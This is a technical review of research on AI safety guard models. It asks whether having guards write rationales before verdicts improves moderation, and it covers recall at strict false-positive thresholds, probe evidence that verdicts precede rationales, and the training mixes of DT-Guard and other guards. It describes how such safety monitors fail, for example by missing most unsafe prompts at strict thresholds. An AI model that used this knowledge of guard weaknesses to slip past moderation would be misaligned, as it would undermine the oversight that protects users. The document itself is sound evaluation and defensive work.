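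Na concludes that rationales bring no measurable improvement "on a fixed base, at both 1.24B and 3B", but no controlled comparison supports the claim about 3 billion parameters. The only model of that size is the released GuardReasoner-3B. Na copied its score of 82.50 from Liu and colleagues and did not train a label-only version of it. The controlled evidence therefore comes from two models, the larger of which has 1.24 billion parameters.

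Na also suggests that the benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. Wrong test labels are another possible explanation. Liu and colleagues asked three people to relabel items that GuardReasoner had apparently got wrong, using its predictions and explanations. With the corrected labels, the largest model's score rose from 84.1 to 91.0. This method favours GuardReasoner, because the annotators reviewed only its apparent errors and its explanations may have persuaded them. Still, if even a quarter of the rise reflects real labelling errors, their effect on the score is larger than any difference between Na's two Llama models.

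### Does the rationale only justify an earlier verdict?

Na explains the result by arguing that the guard reaches a verdict before it writes, and the rationale only justifies it. GuardReasoner's training data could encourage this, since GPT-4o was given the labels and wrote every rationale to fit them. Islam and colleagues criticize such data for teaching a guard to justify a decision without weighing a prompt's innocent readings against its harmful ones.

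In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) had the guard write several rationales for each input and took a majority vote among the resulting verdicts. The vote changed the verdict on only 5.08% of inputs. Na repeated the test on GuardReasoner-VL, a 3-billion-parameter guard that also accepts images. Two rationales for the same input led to different verdicts 2.5% of the time for text and 7.8% for images. Longer rationales were no more likely to end in a correct verdict.

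Resampling compares verdicts reached with different rationales, so it cannot show what the guard would decide without one. Suppose a user hides a request to write a threat inside a role-play, and the guard would label the prompt safe if it answered immediately. If every rationale begins by restating what the user wants, every one may end in "unsafe". The samples would then agree perfectly, even though writing a rationale had corrected the verdict.

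Changing 5% of verdicts can also remove a much larger share of errors, because the changes may be concentrated on the inputs the guard first got wrong. Suppose the first verdict is wrong on 150 of 1,000 prompts and rationales change 50 verdicts, all for the better. Errors then fall by a third, to 100. Na argues that if rationales change a share ε of first verdicts, they correct a wrong one with a probability of at most ε. That bound holds for corrections as a share of all inputs, but not as a share of errors. Na's formula for inherited errors, (1 − ε) times the initial error rate, would put the minimum in this example at about 142.

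The second stage of GuardReasoner's training also indicates how often verdicts depend on the sampled text. For the smallest model, Liu and colleagues collected about 23,000 pairs of right and wrong answers from the first-stage model and three others trained on parts of the corpus. If each model contributed at most one pair per example, then at least one model gave both right and wrong verdicts on between 5% and 18% of the training examples, the borderline cases where a better rationale would be most useful.

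A more direct test would have the same guard answer each test item with and without a rationale, then count how many verdicts improve and how many get worse. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison in training to set the guard's reward. When the guard chooses to reason about a case, the method also samples its answer without reasoning. The guard gains 1.5 points if reasoning corrected a wrong verdict and loses 1.25 if it made a right verdict wrong. If both verdicts are right, it gains 0.8 or 1.0, depending on how hard the case is.

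### Reading the verdict from the model's internal state

Na's second piece of evidence is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the verdict from the guard's hidden state, the vector of numbers the guard computes at each token. Na fitted the probe to hidden states at the verdict, then applied it to states from early and midway through the rationale. The probe's confidence in "harmful" was about 0.67 both at the early token and at the verdict. Na concludes that the verdict is fixed before the guard writes the rationale.

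But the early token is already part of the rationale, so the probe doesn't show the guard's verdict before the rationale began. Equal average confidence also doesn't mean that each prompt kept the same verdict. If 100 prompts moved from safe to harmful and another 100 moved the other way, the average could stay at 0.67. Na would need to report how often the early reading matches the final verdict on the same prompt.

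The probe also may not be detecting a verdict. If 0.67 is the average over harmful prompts, it is low for a decision already made, especially since Na finds that the guard's own verdict probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The probe might be detecting something related, such as whether the prompt mentions violence. "How do I kill a Python process?" could score highly on such a feature early on and still get a verdict of safe.

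*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, a 2026 study of language models on reasoning tasks, tests whether a model's state before the chain of thought begins influences its final answer. A probe can predict the answer from that early state. Shifting the state along the direction the probe uses changes the answer far more than an equally large shift in an unrelated direction, so the early state does influence the result. Another established test inserts a mistake into the reasoning and checks whether the answer follows it. Na's study includes neither test, so it remains plausible but unproven that guard models reach a verdict before they write out their reasoning.

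Na argues that a rationale written from the prompt adds no information. The same is true of the written working in long multiplication, since the two numbers already determine the product, but the working still helps people find it. Na accepts that a rationale could make the verdict easier to compute, and relies on the measurements to show that it doesn't. The argument also leaves out training, when GPT-4o's rationales can teach a small model things that the labels alone do not.

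Na argues that moderation needs little step-by-step computation and, as evidence, reports that a single linear projection of the encoder's output separates harmful from harmless inputs with an AUC of 0.926. But by then the text has passed through many encoder layers trained to make the classes separable. The projection also ranks about 7% of harmful–harmless pairs in the wrong order, and these may include the cases in which a rationale would help.

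### Training with wrong labels

Na also tested how well guards tolerate wrong training labels by corrupting a chosen share of them at random:

| Label-only model | No labels corrupted | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large | 83.04 | 82.16 | 81.54 | 80.56 |
| T5-base | 80.02 | 78.68 | 76.99 | 75.43 |

ModernBERT lost only about 0.8 points for each additional 10% of corrupted labels. With 10% corrupted, it still slightly outscored the released GuardReasoner-1B, which was trained on uncorrupted labels. But neither model in this test writes rationales, so we can't tell from it whether rationale-first training is more or less sensitive to wrong labels. Na argues that a rationale would justify a mistaken first verdict, but this assumes that the verdict comes first, which is disputed.

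Adding a rationale-first model would also require deciding whether to keep or rewrite the rationale when a label changes from safe to unsafe. If the rationale stays the same, it contradicts the new label, and the model might learn to ignore one of them. If GPT-4o writes a new rationale for the wrong label, the model trains on a detailed argument for the mistake, which could well do more damage than the wrong label alone. Rewriting the rationale is closer to how developers would build a real corpus with wrong labels, because GPT-4o justifies whatever label it receives.

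### Evidence from larger models

None of the larger experiments repeats Na's comparison on the GuardReasoner corpus with a sound label-only baseline. ThinkGuard's explanation-first model, at 8 billion parameters, comes closest. It lost two points of F1 on BeaverTails, which agrees with Na's finding of no benefit. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama and the GuardReasoner corpus, but it includes no label-only model trained on the same data. Chegini and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama of that size on the corpus. Overall, they found that reasoning improves accuracy but can reduce recall when few false alarms are allowed. Na's guards show a similar loss of recall.

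Some guards can run with or without reasoning, so comparing the two modes separates the effect of writing a rationale from the effect of training on one. Kazemi Rad and colleagues tested several of these guards on five safety benchmarks. DynaGuard, with 8 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 84.0 without reasoning and 84.8 with it. AdaGuard, built on a small Gemma 4 model, averaged 89.8 without reasoning and 90.0 with it. Reasoning changed AdaGuard's F1 more on some individual benchmarks, raising it from 87.3 to 91.7 on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts with alarming words, and lowering it from 92.9 to 89.6 on Sorry-Bench.

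A 20-billion-parameter safeguard model from OpenAI scored lower when it reasoned more. Its average F1 fell from 91.2 at the low reasoning setting to 90.6 at medium and 82.8 at high, while its average output grew from about 200 tokens to 1,600. All three settings use reasoning, so the results show only that more reasoning can lower F1, not how the model would score without any.

Results are similar for large general models that are prompted to moderate content but not trained as guards. In *GMP* (2026), a moderation benchmark, turning on thinking mode in GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-v3.1 worsened nearly every main measure on one task and gave small, inconsistent gains on another. *GMP* suggests that the models overthink and drift from the literal rules, but it doesn't test this.

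Other results are more favourable to reasoning. Islam and colleagues cite a controlled study from NVIDIA as evidence that reasoning improves data efficiency and generalization. In Na's comparison of guards that accept images, GuardReasoner-VL scored 78.7 on harmful prompts and a 2-billion-parameter label-only guard scored 75.9, but the label-only guard was slightly ahead on harmful replies, at 77.3 to 76.6. The guards have different base models, so rationales may not be the cause of GuardReasoner-VL's lead on prompts. Most of that lead came from images, and on text alone it was about one point. Na thinks reasoning is most likely to help with prompts whose intent is ambiguous.

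## What a written rationale does to recall when few false alarms are allowed

Na's two Llama models had almost the same F1, but F1 describes a guard at a single threshold, and many operators need a stricter one. In a study presented in March 2026, Chegini and colleagues tested guards at the default threshold and at much stricter ones. Their fine-tuned Llama model was more accurate at the default threshold when it wrote a rationale first. But at a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 13.8% of unsafe items with a rationale and 40.0% without one.

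### Reading a score after a rationale

The study covers safety detection, on nine sets of prompts or replies, and hallucination detection, on six sets. Hallucination detection here means checking whether a chatbot's answer agrees with the documents it was given.

Chegini and colleagues tested five general Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models without further training. They also tested three reasoning models, which normally think at length before answering, and suppressed the thinking by inserting an empty block in its place. The fine-tuned models were a Llama-3-8B trained on the GuardReasoner corpus and two versions of Lynx, a hallucination detector.

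To score an item without a rationale, the researchers add the start of an answer, `{"classification": "`, and read the model's probabilities for "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next word. The score is the probability of "Unsafe" divided by the sum of the two. If "Unsafe" has a probability of 0.72 and "Safe" 0.24, the score is 0.75. To score an item with a rationale, they let the model finish writing the rationale, then add the same text and read the same two probabilities, so the score depends on the rationale as well as the item.

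### Higher accuracy, lower recall

These are the results for the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on safety detection, averaged over the nine test sets by size:

| Measure | Without a rationale | With a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| AUC × 100 | 88.4 | 85.5 |
| Recall at 0.1% false positives | 19.8% | 3.7% |
| Recall at 1% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Recall at 3% | 54.8% | 32.2% |
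| Recall at 5% | 62.6% | 46.0% |

Suppose an operator screens 100,000 prompts, 1,000 of them unsafe. At the default threshold, the guard that writes rationales catches about 770 unsafe prompts but also blocks about 15,000 safe ones. If the operator accepts at most 990 false alarms, the guard catches 138 unsafe prompts when it writes rationales and 400 when it doesn't.

Recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was lower with a rationale on all nine test sets. It fell most on XSTest, from 78.2% to zero. The guard with rationales still caught 97.4% of XSTest's unsafe items at the default threshold, so the drop came from safe items to which it gave even higher scores.

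The accuracy gain is also weaker evidence for rationales than it looks. AUC, which measures ranking across all thresholds, was higher without a rationale on eight of the nine sets. On the OpenAI Moderation set, rationales raised accuracy from 66.6% to 81.4% while AUC fell from 95.0 to 92.1. Without rationales, the guard ranked items well but misclassified a third of them, so its threshold was almost certainly badly placed. Moving the threshold might have produced much of the accuracy gain without rationales.

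The models without fine-tuning show the same loss of recall on safety detection, though its size varies:

| Model | Accuracy, no rationale | Accuracy, rationale | Recall at 1%, no rationale | Recall at 1%, rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 54.5% | 65.8% | 21.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0% | 77.7% | 31.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.6% | 78.9% | 33.5% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.4% | 81.9% | 32.6% | 30.4% |
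| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.5% | 81.8% | 36.1% | 24.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4% | 80.6% | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| K2-Think | 81.7% | 82.4% | 39.8% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 81.9% | 80.2% | 39.9% | 22.3% |

The three reasoning models lost 18 to 24 points of recall while their accuracy barely changed. Rationales helped more on hallucination detection, where the model has to compare an answer with a document. They raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Lynx from 71.9% to 83.0%, and its recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell less, from 46.5% to 35.4%. The larger Lynx lost three points of recall, but this figure is a little uncertain. Its AUC and recall on FinanceBench, one of the six test sets, are identical to the smaller model's, which looks like a copying error.

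### How confidence grows

To see where the high scores come from, Chegini and colleagues stopped the rationale after each token, added the start of the answer and read the score. In one example, an untuned Llama-8B judged a safe prompt from ToxicChat. Its score for "unsafe" was 9% at the start of the rationale, so it would have been right without one, but the score reached 99% by the end.

The researchers then averaged these scores over the safe items that each model had wrongly flagged. The average rose steadily towards certainty in both fine-tuned and untuned models. Some rise was inevitable, since an item counts as wrongly flagged only if its score ends above 0.5. Averages for the correctly flagged items would have shown whether confidence grows faster when the flag is wrong.

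In an invented example of how this reduces recall, a test set has 200 safe prompts and 10 unsafe ones, so a false positive rate of 1% allows two false alarms.

| Invented scores | Without a rationale | With a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 unsafe prompts | 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.74, 0.68, 0.61, 0.47, 0.41, 0.28 | 0.999, 0.998, 0.996, 0.995, 0.994, 0.993, 0.992, 0.990, 0.985, 0.03 |
| Safe prompts above 0.5 | 0.66, 0.60, 0.57, 0.55, 0.53, 0.52 | 0.999, 0.998, 0.997, 0.991 |
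| Errors at a threshold of 0.5 | 9 | 5 |
| Unsafe prompts caught with two false alarms | 7 | 2 |

The rationale nearly halves the number of errors. But with a rationale, the operator has to set the threshold above 0.997 to get down to two false alarms, and only two unsafe prompts score that high. Without a rationale, a threshold just above 0.57 leaves two false alarms and catches seven unsafe prompts.

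This loss occurs when safe prompts flagged by mistake score as high as correctly flagged unsafe ones, or higher. Extreme scores alone would not cause it because, as Na also points out, recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on the order of the scores. If the four safe prompts in the right-hand column had all scored 0.98, the guard would still have been very confident and wrong about them, but a threshold of 0.981 would have caught nine unsafe prompts with no false alarms.

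One reason this happens is that a score read after a rationale leaves out the guard's uncertainty about which rationale to write. The guard's overall probability that a prompt is unsafe is

P(unsafe | prompt) = Σ P(r | prompt) · P(unsafe | prompt, r),

where the sum runs over every rationale r it might write. Suppose it reads the note to the neighbour as a threat in 70% of its rationales and as a joke in the other 30%. If its score is 0.99 after the first kind and 0.01 after the second, the overall probability is about 0.70. A single rationale gives either 0.99 or 0.01. Averaging over several rationales would recover the 0.70, but probably for few prompts, since Na found that resampling the rationale rarely changes a guard's verdict.

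### Verdicts that changed

The same experiments are relevant to Na's claim that a guard's verdict is fixed before it writes its rationale. Chegini and colleagues counted how many of Llama-8B's verdicts changed when it wrote a rationale. Without one, it wrongly flagged 1,095 safe items. Writing a rationale corrected 705 of those verdicts but turned 63 correct ones into false alarms, leaving 453 false alarms in total.

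Rationales did change this model's verdicts. On safe items, they corrected about eleven verdicts for every one they made wrong. In the example that rose from 9% to 99%, the verdict also changed while the model wrote. Na studied guards trained on rationales, and that training may make a guard's rationales follow its initial judgment more closely.

A rationale can reduce false alarms at the default threshold yet lower recall at a strict one, because the strict threshold depends on the highest-scoring safe items. On XSTest, QwQ-32B with a rationale had a recall of 25.6% at a 1% false positive rate and 92.3% at 3%, so allowing false alarms on about another 2% of the safe items let it catch most of the unsafe items it had missed.

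### Is polarization the cause?

Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss of recall to polarized confidence, meaning that scores cluster near 0 and 1. *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (2025) offers a similar explanation for ranking search results. It suggests that a model trained to answer only "true" or "false" learns to give partly relevant passages intermediate scores, whereas a model that reasons reaches a firm conclusion and loses those intermediate scores. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) reports that a model checking another classifier's labels became highly confident after reasoning, even when the reasoning was wrong, so thresholds stopped being useful.

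The best evidence against this explanation comes from a retail study, *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua, 2026), which had language models predict whether a shopper would act, for example by using a coupon. The study scored each model's answer both immediately and after a rationale of two to four sentences. The immediate score ranked shoppers better in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task, by 1.5 to 14.5 points of AUC. But the models with the most polarized scores did not reliably lose the most AUC.

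Two other features of the rationales matched the losses better. The worst rationales no longer included the fact that best predicted the outcome, and they were full of stock phrases, with up to a third of them beginning in one of three ways. A model may give the original prompt less weight once it has written a summary. It can still draw on the prompt, though, so Kraisingkorn and colleagues go too far when they argue that whatever the rationale leaves out cannot affect the prediction. A guard could lose information in the same way if it wrote "The user wants to hurt someone" for both a murder plan and a line of dialogue in a thriller, because that rationale omits the details that should give the two different scores.

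Guards can also make overconfident errors without writing a rationale. *Safety Reconstructed* counts the wrong verdicts that guards give with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard, which classifies text directly, ranks unsafe items well but makes substantially more of these errors than a guard that compares how well the text fits each label. So polarization is not unique to rationales, and the retail evidence suggests it is not a good measure of the harm they do.

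### Training on rationales and writing them

The fine-tuned Llama-3-8B can be compared with the same model before fine-tuning:

| Llama-3-8B | Accuracy, no rationale | Accuracy, rationale | Recall at 1%, no rationale | Recall at 1%, rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 80.0% | 77.7% | 31.8% | 29.5% |
| After fine-tuning | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% |

Fine-tuning raised recall at a 1% false-alarm rate by 8.2 points when the model answered immediately, but lowered it by 15.7 points when the model wrote a rationale. Writing a rationale lowered recall by 2.3 points before fine-tuning and by 26.2 points afterwards.

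The experiment can't show whether training on rationales caused the 8.2-point gain in recall. The paper's appendix describes a single fine-tuning run of three passes over the GuardReasoner corpus, in which every example includes a rationale. The two rows of results after fine-tuning therefore appear to come from the same weights, run with and without writing a rationale. That makes the comparison a good test of writing a rationale, but the study has no matching model trained on labels alone. The corpus also contains correct labels, and training on those without rationales might have raised recall by 8.2 points or more.

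The single run may also explain why accuracy without a rationale fell by 3.1 points, because immediate answers were unfamiliar to the model and its default threshold could easily have shifted.

The training data probably contributes to the loss of recall when the guard writes rationales. GPT-4o wrote each training rationale to fit a known label, so a rationale that describes a threat is always followed by "unsafe". The guard learns from this that the rationale determines the label. In use, it writes its own rationale, which may be wrong, but it has learned to be almost certain of the label that follows.

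The retail results give this explanation some support. On one coupon task, writing a rationale raised the untuned model's AUC by 2.2 points, but lowered AUC by 1.5 points in a model trained to answer directly and by 13.7 in a model trained partly on rationales. However, a model trained on invented customer profiles without rationales lost 9.5 points on the same task and 14.5 on another, so training without rationales can also lead to a large loss.

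Fine-tuning also doesn't always lower recall when the model writes a rationale. Chegini and colleagues compared the smaller Lynx, a fine-tuned model, with an untuned Llama-8B on hallucination detection. At a 1% false-positive rate, Lynx's recall was 17.5 points higher when neither model wrote a rationale and 14.5 points higher when both did. However, writing a rationale lowered recall by about 11 points in Lynx, compared with about 8 in the untuned model.

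### LeanGuard at the same threshold

Na reports a similar contrast at a 1% false positive rate, where LeanGuard, the label-only ModernBERT guard, caught 44.8% of unsafe items and a reasoning guard caught 10.1%. In the related study of guards that also accept images, Na found that 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one, which gives an operator almost no choice of threshold.

The two guards also differ in architecture and pretraining, so the 35-point difference has several causes. Na acknowledges this and claims only that the label-only guard keeps far more recall. The two Llama-3.2-1B models that Na trained with and without rationales would be a fairer comparison, but Na reports only their F1.

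The fine-tuned Llama-3-8B caught 40.0% without a rationale and 13.8% with one. These results are close to Na's two figures, although Llama's architecture was the same in both cases. This suggests that most of LeanGuard's advantage comes from answering immediately rather than from its architecture. However, the studies may combine their test sets differently, so the match could be partly luck.

### Where the rationale raises recall

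On CovidQA, a set of medical questions for hallucination detection, QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was 70.6% with a rationale and 26.6% without. Chegini and colleagues attribute the difference to how few false alarms the model raised with a rationale. It wrongly flagged 2.4% of faithful answers at the default threshold, so reaching 1% meant removing slightly more than half of them. The fine-tuned safety guard wrongly flagged 15.3% at that threshold and had to remove about 14 in every 15 false alarms.

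The explanation fits the other large models, since K2-Think and the distilled DeepSeek-R1 also gained at least 35 points on CovidQA. It fits the smaller Lynx less well. With a rationale, Lynx wrongly flagged only 4.2% of faithful answers on CovidQA, but its recall at a 1% false alarm rate was still only 57.4%, compared with 68.8% without one.

Safety detection has exceptions too, although the paper says the loss holds across all models and datasets. On WildGuard prompts, for example, a rationale raised the recall of Qwen2.5-14B from 44.3% to 52.3%. An operator would have to measure recall on its own traffic to know whether a rationale raises or lowers it for a particular guard.

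### Averaging scores and asking for certainty

The most successful remedy is to score each item with and without a rationale and average the two scores. On CovidQA, this raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false-alarm rate to 79.2%, higher than with either score alone. When the score after a rationale is close to 0 or 1, it mainly determines whether the average is above or below 0.5, and the score without a rationale orders the items within each half. Suppose a safe prompt scores 0.999 after a rationale and 0.60 without one, while an unsafe prompt scores 0.994 and 0.84. The scores after a rationale wrongly rank the safe prompt as more dangerous, but averaging corrects the order by giving the safe prompt 0.80 and the unsafe one 0.92.

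Chegini and colleagues write that averaging consistently matches or beats the better of the two modes. Their safety-detection results are slightly less favourable. For Qwen2.5-32B, recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was 33.0% with averaging and 36.1% without a rationale, though averaging raised accuracy from 80.5% to 82.2%. In the other untuned models, averaging was at most 1.3 points better than scoring without a rationale. Averaging also requires the guard to write a full rationale for every item.

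Another remedy is to tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if it is, for example, at least 90% certain. On ToxicChat, that instruction raised QwQ-32B's recall with a rationale from 21.5% to 40.1% and K2-Think's from 35.9% to 55.0%. It had less effect on immediate answers, which still gave better recall overall.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 worked poorly. At a 1% false-alarm rate, QwQ-32B's average recall was 15.5% with a rationale and 10.0% without, and on several test sets it was zero. The stated numbers ranked items much as the token probabilities did, with a correlation above 0.8. But models tend to repeat a few round numbers, and if 2% of safe items share the top value, no threshold can flag only half of them to stay at the 1% limit.

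Chegini and colleagues tested these remedies on models without safety fine-tuning. They report no averaged scores for the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, the guard whose recall fell most when it wrote rationales.

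## Training on rationales but answering with labels only

A guard that outputs only a label answers faster and avoids the loss of recall that writing a rationale can cause. It may still learn from rationales in training. ThinkGuard's critiques, which come after the label, seemed to help on two unfamiliar datasets. Other developers train a guard to write its rationale before the verdict, or as a separate task, and then turn rationales off in use. This raised F1 by 1.5 points in a controlled experiment at NVIDIA, but two of the three mixes of training data tried for a guard called DT-Guard lowered its F1.

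### Labels and rationales as separate tasks

The idea comes from *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, which Hsieh and colleagues published in 2023. Its prefixes keep the two tasks apart, so the model can skip the rationale in use. Hsieh and colleagues had PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, write rationales for four tasks. They then trained a T5 model with 220 million parameters in three ways, with these accuracies:

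| Training | Inference (e-SNLI) | Harder inference (ANLI) | Commonsense questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.4% | 43.6% | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| Rationale and label in one sequence | 88.9% | 43.5% | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| Rationale and label as separate tasks | 89.5% | 49.6% | 63.3% | 65.5% |

Separate tasks worked best on all four datasets, though the gain over labels alone was only about one point on two of them. The one-sequence model did slightly worse than the label-only model on two datasets. It also had to write its rationale before answering, so the table doesn't show whether the training or the writing lowered its scores.

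Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, separated the effect of training on rationales from the effect of writing them before answering by putting the rationale after the label. They trained three small language models on three sets of commonsense questions. Averaged over the nine combinations, accuracy was 64.9% with labels only, 69.9% with the rationale first and 73.2% with the label first. The label-first models could stop after the label, so their gain didn't depend on writing a rationale when answering.

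Much of that gain did not depend on a coherent argument. When Wadhwa and colleagues shuffled the words within each rationale, the average fell only to 72.0% with the label first, but to 32.7% with the rationale first. A few key words from each rationale, chosen by their estimated influence on the label, worked as well as the whole text. Ross and colleagues found that shuffling rationales between examples removed the benefit, so the words apparently need to belong to the right example but don't need to form sentences. If the same is true of guards, a rationale that follows the verdict may teach them much the same thing as marking the harmful words.

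### DT-Guard's training mixes

Ant Group published DT-Guard, a 4-billion-parameter model built on Qwen3, in July 2026. Liu and colleagues, a different team from GuardReasoner's, train it partly on rationales, but in use it outputs only labels: an intent (normal, risky or attack), a risk category and a verdict (safe, unsafe or borderline).

Their corpus has 811,897 prompts and replies from public safety datasets. GLM-5.1, a large language model, wrote the reasoning and gave a verdict on each item. If the verdict matched the dataset's label, the researchers kept the item. If not, they ran GLM-5.1 three more times. When the three runs agreed with each other, human experts checked the new label. When the runs disagreed, the researchers labeled the item "borderline". Borderline items make up 5.5% of the corpus.

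Liu and colleagues trained the same base model on four mixes of this data. The table gives average F1 over ten sets of prompts and seven sets of replies when the models answer with labels only.

| Training targets that include a rationale | Share of corpus | Prompts | Replies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.863 | 0.848 | 0.856 |
| All | 100% | 0.831 | 0.824 | 0.828 |
| A random half | 50% | 0.840 | 0.839 | 0.840 |
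| All borderline items and half of the others | 53% | 0.859 | 0.860 | 0.860 |

Training on rationales for every item lowered F1 on 15 of the 17 test sets. Only the mix that concentrates rationales on borderline items did better than training without rationales, by 0.4 points. Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs, so chance could easily explain a difference that small.

Even the model trained without rationales writes the intent and category before the verdict. Adding the intent label raised the average from 0.851 to 0.856.

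### Large changes behind small averages

The averages hide much larger changes on individual test sets:

| Test set | No rationales | All | Random half | Borderline mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench prompts | 0.995 | 0.805 | 0.866 | 0.998 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.768 | 0.813 | 0.758 | 0.803 |
| ToxicChat | 0.665 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.723 |
| XSTest prompts | 0.874 | 0.847 | 0.860 | 0.936 |
| Sorry-Bench | 0.798 | 0.757 | 0.772 | 0.702 |
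| SafeRLHF replies | 0.818 | 0.771 | 0.830 | 0.826 |

HarmBench alone accounts for more than half of the drop on prompts. Every prompt in it is harmful, so precision is always 100%, and an F1 of 0.805 means the guard caught about 67% of them. The model trained without rationales caught 99%. If HarmBench is excluded, the average F1 on prompts is 0.849 without rationales, 0.834 with all of them, 0.837 with a random half and 0.844 with the borderline mix.

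The HarmBench result may depend more on where a guard sets the boundary between safe and harmful than on rationales. The 8-billion-parameter version of YuFeng-XGuard, an Alibaba guard, scored 0.821 on the same prompts. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), YuFeng-XGuard gives its initial decision in the first token and explains it only when asked.

A similar shift could explain why the borderline mix beat the random half by two points, although the two differ in format for only about 22,000 items. In the borderline mix, every borderline item comes with a rationale, so no label-only example ends in "borderline". A guard trained on this mix has probably learned to choose between safe and unsafe when it answers without a rationale, which would change how it labels doubtful prompts. Its F1 was higher than the random half's on XSTest and ToxicChat, which contain many harmless prompts, and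 lower on Sorry-Bench, a set of requests that a chatbot should refuse. Its F1 was also higher on HarmBench, which doesn't fit this pattern.

### Is the format to blame?

Liu and colleagues attribute the loss from full rationale training to a format mismatch. The guard learned to choose its labels after writing a rationale. With rationales switched off, it has to start with the labels, although every training example started with a rationale. It may have learned what it needs to judge well but be unable to use it without writing a rationale first.

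Letting the fully rationale-trained model write its rationale would test this explanation. A score well above 0.828 would support it. If the score stayed the same, the training itself would be the more likely cause, perhaps because the long rationales reduced the verdict's share of the loss. Liu and colleagues did not run this test on any of their models.

Chegini and colleagues tested their Llama, which they had also trained only on rationales, both with and without writing a rationale before answering. It was more accurate with one, as expected if answering with only a label doesn't match its training. But it ranked items better without one, so the mismatch seems to have shifted its threshold without harming its underlying judgment. If the same thing happened to DT-Guard, adjusting the threshold might recover much of the lost F1.

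Two of DT-Guard's results are hard to explain by a mismatch between training and answering formats alone. The model trained with rationales on a random half of its examples also had about 406,000 label-only examples, which should be ample practice, yet it recovered only 1.2 of the 2.8 points lost with full rationale training. Later training stages also use answers with rationales, which should make a mismatch worse, but label-only F1 rose after each of them.

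### A half-and-half mix that helped

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, obtained the opposite result at NVIDIA with the same half-and-half proportion. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on WildGuardMix, using rationales from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In the mixed version, a random half of the examples had rationales, and a marker before each prompt told the model whether to write one. The researchers tested this version in both modes, which separates the effect of training on rationales from the effect of writing them:

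| Training | Answer in use | Prompts | Replies | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Label | 0.834 | 0.831 | 0.832 |
| Rationales only | Rationale, then label | 0.846 | 0.836 | 0.841 |
| Half and half | Label | 0.849 | 0.844 | 0.847 |
| Half and half | Rationale, then label | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.846 |

Training on rationales added 1.5 points, with no further gain from having the model write them when answering. The label-only model is a reasonable baseline, since it scored the same as the published WildGuard model, but the gain is small enough to need confirmation. Sreedhar and colleagues report standard deviations mostly below 0.5 points, but these cover only variation among four answers sampled from one trained model, not differences between training runs. Alderete and colleagues saw a similar-sized gain in balanced accuracy just from halving the learning rate of a small label-only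 model.

The marker may be why this mix helped and DT-Guard's did not. It lets the model learn two distinct ways of answering, much as the prefixes do in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, and Liu and colleagues describe no similar marker. The rationales could also explain the difference. Sreedhar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 the correct labels, then filtered out or regenerated rationales that mentioned those labels or were repetitive or rambling. Comparing DT-Guard's random half with and without a marker would show how much the marker contributes.

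NVIDIA's newer guard can still either give a label immediately or write a rationale too. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, recommend immediate labels when speed matters and rationales for audits and policy reviews. They found that writing rationales did not consistently improve F1. They have no version trained without rationales, so we can't tell from their results what training on rationales contributes.

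Ant Group's *SingGuard* (2026) avoids the mismatch by putting the verdict first. The guard's answer always begins with "safe" or "unsafe", whether or not reasoning follows, so every training example teaches it to give an immediate verdict. Each part of the answer has its own weight in the loss. One drawback is that the reasoning may only justify the verdict already given. To reduce this, the developers exclude the first word from the update during a later stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards the guard for a correct final answer.

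### DT-Guard's gain from preference training

Most of DT-Guard's improvement came after the experiment with training mixes. Liu and colleagues took the model trained on the borderline mix and had it answer each training item three times. When all three answers were wrong, they trained it further on the correct answer with a rationale, which raised average F1 from 0.860 to 0.864. When only some answers were right, they used direct preference optimization, which GuardReasoner also uses, to favour the right ones. This raised the average to its final 0.878.

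The preference stage trains the guard on both the reasoning and the verdict, because the answers it uses contain rationales. Liu and colleagues conclude that the guard has learned the reasoning and can apply it without writing it out. But they did not give the model trained without rationales the same extra training on hard items, although that model could also have answered each item several times and learned to prefer the right labels. The 2.2-point difference between 0.856 and 0.878 could therefore come from the hard items, the preference method or the rationales.

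The comparison with larger guard models is no better evidence that training on rationales helps, because DT-Guard had almost matched one of them, Qwen3Guard, before any such training. Qwen3Guard has 8 billion parameters, twice as many as DT-Guard, and averaged 0.858 on the same test sets.

### A verdict from a separate head

PerceptGuard, from *Multi2AV-Safety*, is a 3-billion-parameter guard model for requests that combine text, images, audio and video. It can write a rationale, but its verdicts come from two small output layers, one for requests and one for replies. Each layer computes a risk score from the model's hidden state at the end of the input, before any rationale begins.

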